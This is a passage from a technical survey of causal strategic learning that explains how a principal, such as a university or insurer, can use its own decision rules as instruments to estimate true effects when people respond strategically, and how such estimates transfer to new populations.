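To test the method, Harris and colleagues started from a public dataset with the SAT scores, high school grades and college grades of 1,000 students. In an ordinary regression on these data, 100 extra SAT points are associated with about 0.15 extra college grade points, and one extra high school grade point with about 0.59. The researchers then generated artificial applicants so that they would know the true effects, which they set to zero for the SAT and 0.5 for high school grades. They concede that the zero may be contentious, though they base it on earlier research.

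The artificial applicants came from two backgrounds.

| Average before any effort | Disadvantaged | Advantaged |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 800 | 1,000 |
| High school grade average | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| College grades not explained by the two measures | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Disadvantaged applicants also needed more effort to improve. Their SAT scores rose by about 36 points on average in response to the assessment rules, while advantaged applicants' scores rose by about 91. For comparison, real students gain 46 points on average between first and second attempts.

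Harris and colleagues ran the simulation ten times with 5,000 applicants each. The true effect of SAT scores on college grades was zero, but ordinary regression produced an estimate of about 0.05 grade points per 100 extra SAT points, and this error persisted as the number of applicants grew. It arose because advantaged students had both higher SAT scores and higher college grades, so the estimate included some of the effect of their background. The two-stage least squares estimate converged to zero, with an error that shrank roughly as 1/√T.

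The experiment confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, as the simulation guaranteed they would. It provides little evidence about the SAT itself, and Harris and colleagues describe the data as purely illustrative. The simulated university also varied its rules far more than a real one could. It drew the weight on SAT scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a spread of 10, so the weight was negative for more than a third of applicants, who would have gained by doing worse on the test. With realistic changes to the rules, the method would converge much more slowly.

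Harris and colleagues use the estimates for three purposes, one of which is fairness. Suppose two applicants have the same relevant qualifications and the same ability to improve them, but one is better at improving a measure that has no effect on college results. A rule that rewards this measure will favour that applicant, and the gap between their predicted results can be arbitrarily large. The two are treated alike if the rule weights each measure by its true effect.

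Another use is accurate prediction. This is harder than in ordinary regression because changing the weights also changes the applicants' behaviour. An algorithm that ignores this while adjusting the weights step by step can move them in the wrong direction.

The last use is to choose the weights that lead to the best average college results. The university needs only λ from the second step for this, because λ measures how much each weight raises average results. It can skip the third step, which relies on exclusion, the assumption that the weights affect results only through the measures. The university can therefore choose weights this way even when exclusion fails.

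### When effort changes hidden attributes

*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) lets effort change attributes that the principal never sees, which breaks the exclusion condition. For example, a car insurer sees whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Defensive driving and a motorcycle licence each reduce accident costs by one unit per unit of the attribute, while owning a car and driving a minivan have no direct effect. Customers who buy a new car to get a better price drive much more carefully to protect it, which adds two units of defensive driving. Customers who get a motorcycle licence become thrill-seekers and lose two units of defensive driving.

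An insurer that used its pricing rule as an instrument would misestimate the effects of both car ownership and the licence on safety. Rewarding car ownership makes customers two units safer for each unit of car ownership it induces, so the estimated effect is 2 when the true effect is 0. Rewarding the licence makes customers one unit safer through the licence itself but two units less safe through reckless driving, so the estimated effect is −1 when the true effect is +1.

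Harris and colleagues show that no other method could recover the true effects in general. Suppose the outcome is βx + γh, where x is visible, h is hidden, and the two are always equal. Then β = 1 and γ = 1 produce exactly the same data as β = 2 and γ = 0. Shavit and colleagues recover the true effects only when the principal can see every attribute that matters. The principal then picks a rule that makes agents vary their attributes in informative ways, and estimates the effects with ordinary regression.

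But the insurer may not need the true effects if it wants its customers to drive more safely. It can use a simple procedure from Shavit and colleagues. It first publishes a rule that rewards nothing and records the average outcome, then rewards each visible feature in turn and records how much the average changes. In the example, the changes are +2 for car ownership, 0 for minivans and −1 for motorcycle licences, and the best rule weights the features in those proportions. It penalises motorcycle licences even though a licence in itself makes a driver safer. These measured changes are the same quantity as λ, so Harris and colleagues can stop after the second step when they want to improve outcomes.

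Admissions could easily have the same problem. Suppose each unit of studying also gives applicants better work habits, which add h points at college but don't show in the test score. The ratio is then 1 + h. The university can still use it to decide whether to count the test, since counting it does raise average results by 1 + h. But if h is 1, the university will estimate that each test point is worth two points at college. It might then spend the equivalent of 1.5 college points per applicant on coaching that raises scores by one point without improving habits, for a net loss of half a point each. A later section covers what a principal can do without a valid instrument.

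### When agents ignore the principal

In many experiments, people can refuse what the experimenter assigns. *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* (Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021) cites an evaluation of an American job training programme in which about 60% of the workers assigned to training took it, as did roughly 2% of the control group. Comparing trained with untrained workers could mislead, because more productive workers may be keener to train. The random assignment is a valid instrument, however, and it raised the share of workers who trained by 58 percentage points. If the group assigned to training earned, say, $580 more on average, the estimated effect of training would be $580/0.58 = $1,000.

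This calculation assumes that training helps everyone equally. The strategic MDP similarly assumes that the type adds a term to the reward but doesn't change the effect of the feedback. If training helps some people more than others, the ratio measures the effect only among those whose behaviour the instrument changed. Suppose half the applicants respond strongly to the test (k = 2) and gain half a point at college per point scored, while the other half never study but would gain 1.5 points per point scored if they did. Counting the test raises the average score by 1 and the average result by 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5, although the average effect across all applicants is 1.

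The instrument fails the relevance condition if everyone ignores the assignment. Ngo and colleagues consider a planner who recommends a treatment to people arriving one at a time, when nobody yet knows whether it works. Some people expect it to help and take it whatever the planner recommends, while others expect harm and refuse, so the recommendation doesn't affect who takes the treatment.

Their solution is to make the recommendation worth following. The planner first lets some people choose for themselves and records the results, which later arrivals cannot see. If those who took the treatment did better by more than their background could explain, the planner recommends it to everyone. Otherwise the planner recommends it only to a small, random share of people. A sceptic who receives a recommendation can't tell whether it reflects good evidence or the random draw. If the share is small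 enough, good evidence is likely enough that the sceptic should accept.

In their model, the planner can recommend the treatment at random to at most a share P/(P + 4m) of people, where P is the probability that sceptics give to such strong evidence turning up, and m is the harm they expect from the treatment. With P = 0.2 and m = 0.1, the limit is a third. The planner must know these beliefs, and the sceptics must reason correctly about the planner's strategy. Both requirements seem demanding for real patients or workers, and Ngo and colleagues tested the method only in simulations.

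Xiao (2025) starts from the same difficulty in *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Effects in Strategic Equilibrium Systems*, which studies agents who choose a treatment based on what they believe about its effects and who may also try to influence the estimates in their own favour. Doubly robust estimation combines a model of who takes the treatment with a model of the outcomes, and needs only one of the two to be correct. The standard version assumes the researcher has measured every confounder, which is implausible when agents act on private beliefs. Xiao adapts the method to agents who respond strategically.

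### When the university sees only the students it admits

*Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2023) shows that the independence condition fails when the university learns college grades only for the students it admits. Admission depends on both the assessment rule and the applicant's type, so the two become related among admitted students even if they were unrelated among all applicants.

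Suppose the university in the example admits half its applicants. When it ignores the test, it admits students by lottery, and they average 0 on both the test and the college result. When it counts the test, it admits the higher scorers, who are all drilled applicants with a score of 2 and a college result of 0. The ratio is 0/2 = 0, so the test score again appears to have no effect.

Vo and colleagues solved this problem for universities that admit applicants by rank. If a university multiplies all its weights by the same positive number, applicants change how hard they work, but their order stays the same. The university therefore admits the same mix of types, and any change in average results comes from the change in effort. In the example, doubling the weight on the test from 1 to 2 raises the score of the admitted students from 2 to 3 and their college result from 0 to 1, so the ratio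 of the two changes is 1, which is the correct value.

This requires every applicant to improve by the same amount in response to a given rule. Otherwise, heavier weights would move the better test-takers up the ranking. The assumption is doubtful because some participants in the Kenyan phone experiment found manipulation twice as easy as others did.

Vo and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation based on the admissions experiment, in which a college admitted the top half of its applicants. Ordinary regression and two-stage least squares both remained biased, while the new method converged to the true effects. However, students admitted under a rule based on the true effects had an average college result of 2.511, the same as those admitted under a rule based on the biased regression. A rule chosen directly to maximise admitted students' results gave an average of 2.530.

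Competition between colleges makes estimation harder. Who enrols at one college depends partly on who the others admit, so a college that rescales its weights alone can still end up with a different mix of types. Vo and colleagues therefore propose that all colleges rescale their weights in the same rounds, supervised by a regulator. In a simulation with three colleges, two cooperated from the start. When the third joined them, its estimates became much more accurate, and those of the other two also improved.

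## Estimating the reward and transition functions

Two-stage least squares suits the university because the effect of each measure is a single number. In the strategic MDP, the reward and transition functions can be nonlinear, the state can take a huge number of values, and the principal may want to represent both functions with a model such as a neural network. The principal then needs a way to measure how well any candidate function satisfies the moment equation.

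A candidate reward function R violates the equation at a state and action by its average error there:

u(s, a) = E[R(s, a, e) − r | s, a]

Yu et al. and Hu et al. both score a candidate by its projected loss, which is the average of u² over the states and actions in the data. In the admissions example, where a coin toss decides whether the test counts, the projected loss ranks the models as follows.

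| Candidate | Average squared error | Projected loss |
|---|---|---|
| True function, e | 4 | 0 |
| Regression on the score alone, 0.8 − 0.6e | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Regression on rule and score, 2a − e | 0 | 0 |

Least squares ranks the true function last, while the projected loss ranks it tied for first with 2a − e, which also satisfies the moment equation.

### Why the loss needs a second function

With two rules and one state, the university can compute u by averaging the errors of everyone who faced each rule. With many states, most pairs of state and action appear only once in the records, so the university has only one error for each. The square of a single error estimates u² plus the variance of the errors, so minimizing it is least squares again. For example, the true function's error is +2 or −2 for every applicant, so its square is always 4 even though the average error is 0. If two independent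 agents had faced exactly the same state and action, the product of their errors would average to u², but real records rarely contain two such agents.

Both papers get around this with an identity that holds for any number u:

u²/2 = max over f of (f·u − f²/2)

The maximum is at f = u. Applying the identity at every state and action turns f into a function, and half the projected loss becomes

max over f of { E[f(s, a) × (R(s, a, e) − r)] − ½ E[f(s, a)²] }

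The principal can replace both expectations with plain averages over its records, because the expression no longer squares a conditional average. Its estimate is the R that minimizes this maximum.

The errors of the regression 0.8 − 0.6e average +0.8 when the university ignores the test and −0.8 when it counts it. The best f equals these averages, which gives 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32. The true function's errors average zero under each rule, so no f can give more than zero.

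*Minimax Estimation of Conditional Moment Models* (Dikkala, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a zero-sum game between a modeller who chooses R and an adversary who looks for a violated moment equation. It proves that if the adversary has enough functions to choose from and its objective includes the penalty on f², the projected error shrinks about as fast as the complexity of the function classes allows. The results cover classes including sparse linear functions, random forests and neural networks.

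Their analysis requires independent records, as does that of Yu and colleagues. Live interaction doesn't produce them, so Hu and colleagues add up the loss over all the policies played so far and apply Freedman's inequality, which limits how far a sum can stray from zero when each term averages zero given everything that came before. This condition holds here because each new agent's type is independent of the past.

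### Moment equations for transitions

In Yu and colleagues' model, where the next state is G∗(s, a, e) plus a disturbance, the transition function satisfies the same kind of equation as the reward:

E[G∗(s, a, e) − s′ | s, a] = 0

where s′ is the next state. If the state is a list of numbers, such as the stock of each product, the principal solves one min-max problem for each number.

This form is awkward when the next state is a category, such as whether a product is in stock or sold out next month. Adding Gaussian noise to "sold out" makes little sense, but the principal can still compare probabilities. Let g equal 1 if the product is sold out and 0 otherwise. For a given recommendation, a good model's predicted probability of selling out, averaged over the customers' purchases that followed, should match how often the product sold out.

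Hu and colleagues apply this idea to any function g of the next state. Let P∗g(s, a, e) be the average of g over the next states that P∗ predicts. Their equation is

E[g(s′) − P∗g(s, a, e) | s, a] = 0

The loss for a candidate P now has two maximisations, one over f as before and one over g. The principal uses the transitions only to work out how valuable the next state is, so it can limit g to the value functions that could come up in planning instead of testing every possible g, which would be infeasible.

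In the additive model, the equation holds because the disturbance has zero mean and the type is independent of the state and action. In the general model, it is an additional restriction. A customer's type may make a sell-out more or less likely for a given purchase, but these effects must average to zero over everyone who faced the same state and action. They need not do so if, say, the type matters only for customers who buy cameras, since some types buy more cameras than others.

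### What the function classes must contain

Both papers assume that the true reward and transition functions are among the candidates (realizability). They also need the class of f to contain the average error of every candidate at each state and action, E[R − R∗ | s, a]. Hu and colleagues also need the class of g to contain the optimal value function of every candidate model.

The example shows why the class of f matters. For a candidate c + m·e, the average error under rule a is c + (m − 1)a, so f must be able to take different values under the two rules. If f could only be a constant, the loss would check only the overall average error. The regression 0.8 − 0.6e would then pass, because its average errors under the two rules, +0.8 and −0.8, cancel.

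A class of f that is too large is also a problem. If every state-action pair appears once and f can take any value at each pair, the best f equals the error on each record. The loss is then half the ordinary squared error, so the principal gets the same biased estimate as with least squares. The class therefore has to be rich enough to detect systematic errors but too limited to fit the noise.

Linear functions f are enough if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the average of each feature, given the state and action, is linear in a second set of known features of the state and action. Yu and colleagues show that with n records the projected error is then at most on the order of d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features in the larger set.

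Realizability rarely holds exactly, and Yu and colleagues also bound the error when it fails. This bound includes the distance from the true function to the nearest candidate and the distance from the required average errors to the nearest f. Larger classes reduce both distances but make estimation noisier. The bound multiplies these distances by the ill-posedness measure, so a slightly wrong class can lead to a large estimation error when the instrument is weak.

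### From the visible error to the full error

A candidate with a small projected loss is accurate on average at each state and action. A principal who wants to predict the effect of a coaching course or serve a different population also needs it to be accurate at each value of the feedback.

Let ν = R − R∗ be a candidate's error. The full error is the average of ν² over all states, actions and feedback. The projected error first averages ν over the feedback at each state and action, then squares it, then averages again. The ratio of the two is

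E[ν(s, a, e)²] / E[ (E[ν(s, a, e) | s, a])² ]

This ratio is never less than 1, because averaging errors before squaring them never gives a larger result than squaring them first. The ill-posedness measure is the largest ratio among all the candidates. Hu and colleagues call it τ, while Yu and colleagues call it τ², so a ratio of 400 means τ is 400 in Hu and colleagues' paper and 20 in Yu and colleagues' paper.

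In the admissions example, let all applicants respond to the test with strength k, so that e = k·a + t, and let the candidates be c + m·e. Write the error as ν = c′ + m′e. Under rule a, its average is c′ + m′ka, and the type adds variation of m′t around that average. Since t² = 1, the full error equals the projected error plus m′². The ratio is therefore

1 + m′² / E[(c′ + m′ka)²]

The worst candidate makes the denominator as small as possible. With both rules equally common, the best it can do is c′ = −m′k/2, which leaves m′²k²/4. The largest ratio is

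1 + 4/k²

For k = 1, the ratio is 5. The candidate that reaches this ratio predicts a college result of 0.5 for everybody. Its full error relative to the true function is 1.25, the variance of the scores. But its predictions are off by only half a point on average under each rule, so its projected error is 0.25. If applicants respond a tenth as strongly (k = 0.1), the ratio is 401.

Each paper's policy guarantee requires an amount of data proportional to this ratio. By that measure, a university whose applicants hardly respond to the test needs about 80 times as many records as one with k = 1.

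### Weak instruments

When k = 0.1, the university's instrument is weak because counting the test raises the average score by only 0.1. With 400 applicants split evenly between the rules, the average type in the two groups typically differs by about 0.1 by chance alone.

Suppose the applicants who faced the test include slightly more drilled ones, so their average type is 0.05 higher. Their scores are 0.15 higher and their college results 0.05 higher, so the ratio estimate is 0.33. If their average type is 0.05 lower, their scores are 0.05 higher and their college results 0.15 higher, so the estimate is 3, although the true effect is 1 in both cases.

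Lin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Policy Improvement with Terrible but Valid Instruments*, briefly review decades of research on weak instruments. When instruments are weak, two-stage least squares can be badly biased, and the usual confidence intervals misleading, even in large samples. The remedy is to use confidence sets that remain valid however weak the instrument is. But if the effect might be arbitrarily close to unidentified, any such set must sometimes be unbounded.

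The university can construct a confidence set by testing, for each possible slope m, whether r − m·e has the same average under both rules, allowing for chance. In a sample of 400 applicants where the two groups happen to have the same mix of types, the test at the usual 95% level rules out only slopes between −3.08 and −0.32. With 40,000 applicants and the same balance of types between groups, the set shrinks to slopes between 0.67 and 1.49.

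A principal can sometimes strengthen its own instrument, unlike an economist working with historical data. In the example, the response is k·a, so giving the test ten times the weight would make up for k = 0.1, though applicants might not accept that.

### Errors that no amount of data can reveal

So far the candidates have depended on the score alone. Suppose instead that they may depend on the assessment rule and the score in any way at all. Consider the error

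ν = e − E[e | a]

which is the gap between an applicant's score and the average score under the same rule. It averages zero under each rule, so its projected error is zero, but its full error is the variance of scores within a rule, which is 1. The ratio is 1/0. The university could add any multiple of this error to the true function, and the result would satisfy the moment equation perfectly. Subtracting it twice gives e − 2(e − a) = 2a − e, the misleading regression.

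The same construction works in any strategic MDP. If we subtract from any function of state, action and feedback its average at each state and action, the instrument can't detect what remains. Both core papers claim to allow "general function approximation", but an unrestricted neural network of all three inputs would have an infinite τ. The function class has to restrict how the action enters the reward, and that restriction must come from knowledge of the problem because the data can't supply it.

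Yu and colleagues impose such restrictions in their applications. In their version of the admissions problem, the reward depends only on the applicant's measures. In their recommendation example, it depends on the inventory and on what the customer bought, so a recommendation the customer ignores does not affect profit. A known direct effect, such as the cost of advertising a product, would also be harmless, since the company can subtract it first.

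Other work on confounded decision processes builds the restriction into the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a model by Liao and colleagues in which the instrument is a separate variable that shifts the action and does not appear in the transition function. In the strategic MDP, the principal's action is both the instrument and an input to the function it is supposed to identify, so any analysis has to address how the action enters that function.

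Excluding the action is not always enough, because the instrument also needs enough distinct values. As Lin and Syrgkanis point out, an instrument with finitely many values gives only finitely many equations. With k = 1 and two rules, suppose the university allows a curved effect of scores, c + m·e + q·e². It has two equations for three unknowns. Every function of the form

e + q(e² − e − 1)

has the right average result under both rules. A third rule that gives the test double weight (a = 2) would settle the matter. The average of e² − e − 1 under that rule is 2, so any q other than 0 would show up as an error of 2q.

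A third rule can also reveal a direct effect of the action, as can applicants who hear about the rule too late. Suppose studying has a limit, so that average scores are 0, 1 and 1 at weights of 0, 1 and 2. Any difference in college results between weights 1 and 2 is then a direct effect. The university could use this effect to correct the comparison between weights 0 and 1, but only by assuming that the direct effect is proportional to the weight.

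### Two definitions of the ill-posedness measure

Yu and colleagues take the ratio over the recorded data, so their τ is finite only if the past policy varied the principal's actions enough. If a company always recommended the same product in a given state, it can learn little from its records about how customers in that state respond, and it cannot change those records. For a linear class, the principal can at least estimate τ before relying on it, because the ratio depends only on states, actions and feedback, which the principal observes.

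Hu and colleagues take the largest ratio over all candidates and all policies, because a principal that learns as it goes doesn't know in advance which policies it will play. Read literally, their definition makes τ infinite at the first step for almost any useful class.

Every episode in their model starts from the same state, where a deterministic policy always takes the same action. The state and action therefore never vary, and the instrument is a constant. Suppose the university always counts the test, with k = 1, and the scores are 0 and 2. A candidate function that predicts a score of 1 for everyone is right on average, so its projected error is zero, but its full error is 1.

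The same thing happens in every linear class with at least two coefficients. Keeping the average prediction unchanged at one state and action imposes only one equation on the coefficients, so some nonzero change to them always satisfies it. That change has a positive full error unless the feedback is so uninformative that the change alters no prediction. The true function must also lie away from the edge of the class, so that the changed function is still a candidate. Hu and colleagues illustrate their main theorem with linear functions of d features, but their bound on the number of episodes is proportional to τ, so it is infinite when d is at least 2.

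Their proof needs less than the definition demands. It applies τ to the sum of the errors over all the policies played, so what matters is the ratio in the pooled data. If the university ignores the test in a share q of episodes and counts it in the rest, the pooled ratio for candidates c + m·e is

1 + 1/(k²q(1 − q))

This is finite as long as the university uses both rules. The algorithm plays a uniformly random policy in the first episode only. Suppose it counts the test in every episode after that. After 1,000 episodes, the expected share q is 1/2,000 and the ratio at that share is about 2,000. After 2,000 episodes, the ratio is about 4,000. The ratio grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the bound on the average full error never shrinks.

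Randomizing a fixed share of episodes would fix this. If the university tosses a coin in 10% of episodes and counts the test in the others, q is 5% and the ratio stays at about 22 however long it continues. The university would then use the worse rule in one episode out of 20. Hu and colleagues' algorithm may well vary its actions anyway, because it tries any policy that might still be the best. But once it settles on one action, the share of the others shrinks, and nothing in the algorithm keeps that share above a fixed level.

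At later steps the state varies across episodes, and this variation can serve as an instrument even under a deterministic policy, but only if the class also restricts how the state enters the reward.

### How fast rich classes can be learned

An error can be detectable in principle but very hard to detect. Suppose the university distributes the weight a uniformly between 0 and 2π, and scores are normally distributed around a with standard deviation 1. Let the candidate's error be sin(je), a wave whose frequency increases with j. Averaging over applicants who faced the same weight reduces the wave's amplitude.

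| Error | Average at weight a | Full error divided by projected error |
|---|---|---|
| sin(e) | 0.61 sin(a) | 2.7 |
| sin(2e) | 0.14 sin(2a) | 55 |
| sin(3e) | 0.011 sin(3a) | 8,103 |

Each of these errors changes the averages, so the true function is identified. But if the class contains waves of ever higher frequency, the ratio has no upper limit and τ is infinite. The problem is then ill-posed, meaning that estimates are unstable because a tiny error in the averages can correspond to a huge error in the function.

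The difficulty of estimation depends on how quickly the instrument's signal fades from one component of the function to the next. Econometricians call the problem mildly ill-posed if the signal fades polynomially with the component's index, and severely ill-posed if it fades exponentially. *On rate optimality for ill-posed inverse problems in econometrics* (2007) derives lower bounds on any estimator's error in both cases. Hall and Horowitz had already derived a lower bound for the mild case in 2005.

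Hu and colleagues cite this work to argue that some dependence on τ is unavoidable. In their summary, if the signal fades like j^−α, the mean squared error after n records is at least on the order of n^(−β/(β+α)), where β reflects the smoothness of the true function. In an ordinary regression with a fixed number of coefficients, halving the mean squared error takes twice as many records. At the rate in this bound, it takes four times as many when α = β and 16 times as many when α = 3β.

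Yu and colleagues handle infinite τ for one family of rich classes, called kernel classes, in which a function is a sum of infinitely many components of decreasing size. They replace the single ratio with the largest full error among candidates whose projected squared error is at most δ². The weak signal magnifies the error in the first few components. The remaining components are small by assumption, so the principal can ignore them. The best cutoff between the two groups depends on how fast each sequence shrinks.

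| Size of the j-th component | Signal from the j-th component | Full squared error, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, e^−j | Power, j^−a | δ² × log(1/δ)^a |
| Power, j^−b | Power, j^−a | δ^(2b/(a+b)) |
| Power, j^−b | Exponential, e^−j | A power of 1/log(1/δ) |

Here a and b are exponents. In the first row the principal loses almost nothing. In the second, with a = b, a projected squared error of 0.0001 allows a full squared error of about 0.01. The last row is much worse, because reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 only divides the full error by a constant. The 1/√n rates in both core papers therefore apply to classes with a finite τ, such as linear functions of a fixed number of features, provided the principal's actions change those features in enough different ways.

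The components' steady fading also requires the reward to depend on the feedback alone, because it relies on a mathematical property called compactness. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Instrumental Variable Regression and L2 Convergence Guarantees without Identification or Closedness*, note that this property fails whenever the instrument is also one of the function's inputs. An error that depends only on the state and action passes through the averaging unchanged, however complicated it is.

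### Learning when many functions fit

Bennett and colleagues drop the assumption that only one function satisfies the moment equation. They estimate the solution with the smallest average square, which exists and is unique whenever the equation has a solution. Their estimator also solves a min-max problem, but the second function enforces the moment equation as a constraint, and the penalty applies to the candidate's size instead of to f.

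This lets them require only that the class of f contain one suitable function, rather than every candidate's average error. In exchange, they assume a source condition, which roughly means that the solution consists mostly of components that are easy to detect through the instrument. Earlier methods with comparable guarantees assumed both the source condition and the stronger requirement on the class. Bennett and colleagues argue that these two assumptions conflict, because a change in how fast the signal fades makes one less plausible when it makes the other more so. For fairly simple classes, their estimator's full error shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many records.

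The estimator converges to a definite function, but it may not be the true one. If the university doesn't restrict how the rule and the score enter the reward function, the smallest solution in the admissions example is R = a. This solution gives the right average under each rule but implies that scores have no effect on college results. A university that believed it would again turn down the worthwhile coaching course.

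Lin and Syrgkanis show that following the smallest solution can do harm. They consider small changes to a treatment, such as a drug dose. In their example, a coin toss assigns patients to one of two protocols, and the true response to dose x is 3cos(x) − cos(2x). A researcher who considers all functions p·cos(x) + q·cos(2x) learns from the two protocols only that p + q = 2. The smallest solution is cos(x) + cos(2x). If doctors moved each dose slightly in the direction that increases this function, patients would do worse on average, by half a unit per unit of step size.

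They instead pick the solution with the smallest average squared slope, which here is 1.6cos(x) + 0.4cos(2x). Moving doses in the direction in which this function rises improves the average outcome by 1.6 units per unit of step size. They prove that, to a first approximation, moving doses this way never lowers the average outcome, whichever solution is the true one. Any mixture of two solutions is also a solution, so moving from the chosen function h towards the true function g cannot reduce the average squared slope. The average of g′h′, which is the gain from the change, is therefore at least the average of (h′)², which can't be negative.

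The method doesn't require a limit on τ. A weak instrument reduces the guaranteed improvement, in the extreme case to zero, but the guarantee still holds. For the university that lets the rule enter freely, the solution R = a doesn't depend on the score, so the method recommends leaving scores alone. If the university knows that the rule has no direct effect and considers only functions c + m·e, the only solution left is e, and the method recommends raising scores.

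The guarantee covers only small changes, and it holds only on average over the people in the data. In the drug example, patients on very low doses end up slightly worse off even under the safe choice, so a change that helped the original population could harm one with more of these patients.

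## Moving a policy to a different population of agents

A principal often wants to apply what it has learned to people who did not supply the data. A university may have years of records on local applicants and plan to recruit abroad, or a company may test its recommendations in one city and use them in another. In both cases, the data come from a source population and the policy is applied to a target population.

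In the strategic MDP, the reward function R∗ and the transition function P∗ carry over from the source population to the target population. They describe what a given state, action and feedback lead to, such as how much one more point on a test adds to college results. The distribution of types and the way agents respond to the principal do not carry over. Yu and colleagues let target agents differ from source agents in their types, their payoffs, the feedback they produce and the direct effect of their type on the reward. Hu and colleagues use one feedback process F for both populations for simplicity, but they note that it can differ and that the principal never needs to know the source's version.

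R∗ applies to a new population only if feedback has the same effect on everyone. In an earlier example, the instrument gave an estimate of 0.5 because it left out the applicants who never studied but would have gained 1.5. If the university then recruited only people like them, and free coaching got them to study, each point would be worth three times the estimate.

### Building the aggregated model

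Once the principal has estimated R∗ and P∗, it can plan for the target population by averaging over the target's agents. Both papers call the result the aggregated model. The principal builds it for each state s and action a as follows.

1. It takes the types in the proportions in which they occur in the target population, p(t).
2. For each type, it works out how likely each value of the feedback is, F(e | s, a, t). This already includes the agent's best response to the action.
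3. It evaluates R∗(s, a, e) at each value of the feedback and averages the results over feedback and types.
4. It averages the next-state probabilities P∗(s′ | s, a, e) in the same way.

In symbols, Hu and colleagues define

R̄(s, a) = Σ p(t) Σ F(e | s, a, t) × R∗(s, a, e)

P̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ p(t) Σ F(e | s, a, t) × P∗(s′ | s, a, e)

where the outer sums run over types and the inner ones over feedback. Neither types nor feedback appear on the left-hand side, so R̄ and P̄ make up an ordinary Markov decision process, which the principal can solve in the usual way.

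In the running example, scores were e = a + t and college results were r = e − 2t. Suppose the university now recruits in a region where half the applicants still come from schools that drill pupils for the test, but everyone responds to the test three times as strongly (k = 3), so scores are e = 3a + t. The next table compares the true average results with three models' predictions.

| Rule | Scores in the target | True average result | Corrected model, e | Regression on a and e, 2a − e | Regression on e alone, 0.8 − 0.6e |
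|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the test (a = 0) | −1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Count the test (a = 1) | 2, 4 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |

In the source population, the model 2a − e led to the right decision because its bias cancelled when the average score was a. In the target population the average score is 3a, so the model predicts 2a − 3a = −a. The university therefore ignores the test, which it would count under the corrected model, and loses 3 points per applicant.

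A university could also ignore the feedback and use only the fact that counting the test raised average results by 1. That would lead to the right choice here, but only because counting the test has no downside. If it had a downside equal to 2 points per applicant, the university would reject it based on the source data, even though it would bring a net gain of 1 in the target population. To predict the gain of 3, the university has to know both what a point on the test is worth and how many points the new applicants will add.

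### What the principal has to know about the target

Hu and colleagues require the principal to know the target's type distribution and its feedback process. They argue that the best policy depends on both, and that a principal who cannot interact with the target needs at least some passive observations of it. The principal could use these to estimate the types, for example by clustering. They add that Myerson's theory also assumes a known type distribution. They expect the feedback process to be fairly easy to determine in practice, either from public knowledge or from the principal's market research.

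The principal needs some knowledge of this sort, because the university can't learn from the source data whether k is 1 or 3 elsewhere. But the requirement is stricter than necessary. Types and F affect the aggregated model only through the overall distribution of feedback for each state and action, so the university doesn't need to know who went to a drilling school as long as it knows what scores each rule would produce.

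Passive observation may not be enough to learn even that. Suppose the target region already counts the test and the average score there is 1.8. This could be because applicants respond more strongly (k = 1.8) and the two types are equally common, or because they respond as before (k = 1) but 90% come from drilling schools, so that t averages 0.8. Counting the test raises results by 1.8 in the first case and by 1 in the second, so if it is worth counting only when the gain exceeds 1.5, the region should count it in the first case but not in the second. Clustering the scores would reveal two groups and their sizes, but not what either group would score if the test didn't count.

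Market research would have to measure responses directly, as the Kenyan phone experiment did, because survey answers were a poor substitute in that experiment. Economic theory can assume that the type distribution is known, but a real principal has to estimate it, and the guarantee of Hu and colleagues does not cover errors in that estimate. If counting the test had a cost of 2 and the university believed that k was 1.5 when it was 3, it would turn down a net gain of 1, however well it had learned R∗.

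The method looks most useful where feedback arrives long before rewards. The university could vary its rule in the new region and record test scores within months, while college grades would take years. If it could also observe the grades, it could compare the rules directly and would not need to transfer anything.

### Why the principal cannot simply reweight its records

A common way to adapt data to a new population is importance sampling, which gives more weight to the cases that are more common there than in the source. If 80% of the target's applicants came from drilling schools and 50% of the source's did, each drilled applicant's record would get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and every other record a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The university can't do this because it doesn't know which records belong to drilled applicants, or how common they are in the source. Hu and colleagues rule out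 the technique for this reason and add that confounding would also interfere with it.

However, the university sees its source applicants' scores and, by assumption, knows the distribution of scores in the target. It could therefore weight records by score, but confounding causes problems for this approach.

Suppose drilled applicants in the target respond as before (k = 1) and undrilled ones respond three times as strongly (k = 3). When the test counts, everyone scores 2. The drilled applicants get 0 at college and the others get 4, for an average of 2. The only source applicants who scored 2 under this rule were drilled, and they all got 0 at college. Reweighting the source records therefore gives a predicted average of 0, while the corrected model, R∗ = e, gives 2. Weighting by score is safe when an applicant with a given score under a given rule is just as likely to be drilled in the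 target as in the source.

### The transfer coefficient

The principal never learns R∗ exactly, and an error that is small among source agents may be large among target agents. The transfer coefficient measures how much larger it can get. If ν = R − R∗ is a candidate's error, the coefficient is the largest value over all candidates of

E_target[ν(s, a, e)²] / E_source[ν(s, a, e)²]

Errors in the transition function have a ratio of the same form.

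Suppose the university chose between the two rules by coin toss in the source, where k = 1, and plans to count the test in the target, where k = 3. The source scores are −1, 0, 1 and 2, all equally common, and the target scores are 2 and 4, also equally common. If the university overestimates the value of a point by 0.1, its error is 0.1e. The average squared error is 0.015 in the source and 0.1 in the target, a ratio of 6.67. The largest ratio among all candidates c + m·e is 6.68, so the coefficient is about 6.7.

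This calculation follows Yu and colleagues, who compare the recorded data with what the best policy would produce in the target. They write the ratio as the square of a coefficient, which would be about 2.6 here. Hu and colleagues compare the two populations under the same policy and take the ratio for the worst policy. In the example, that policy is to count the test every time, and the ratio is 5.8. In both papers, the data needed for the policy guarantee grows in proportion to the ratio.

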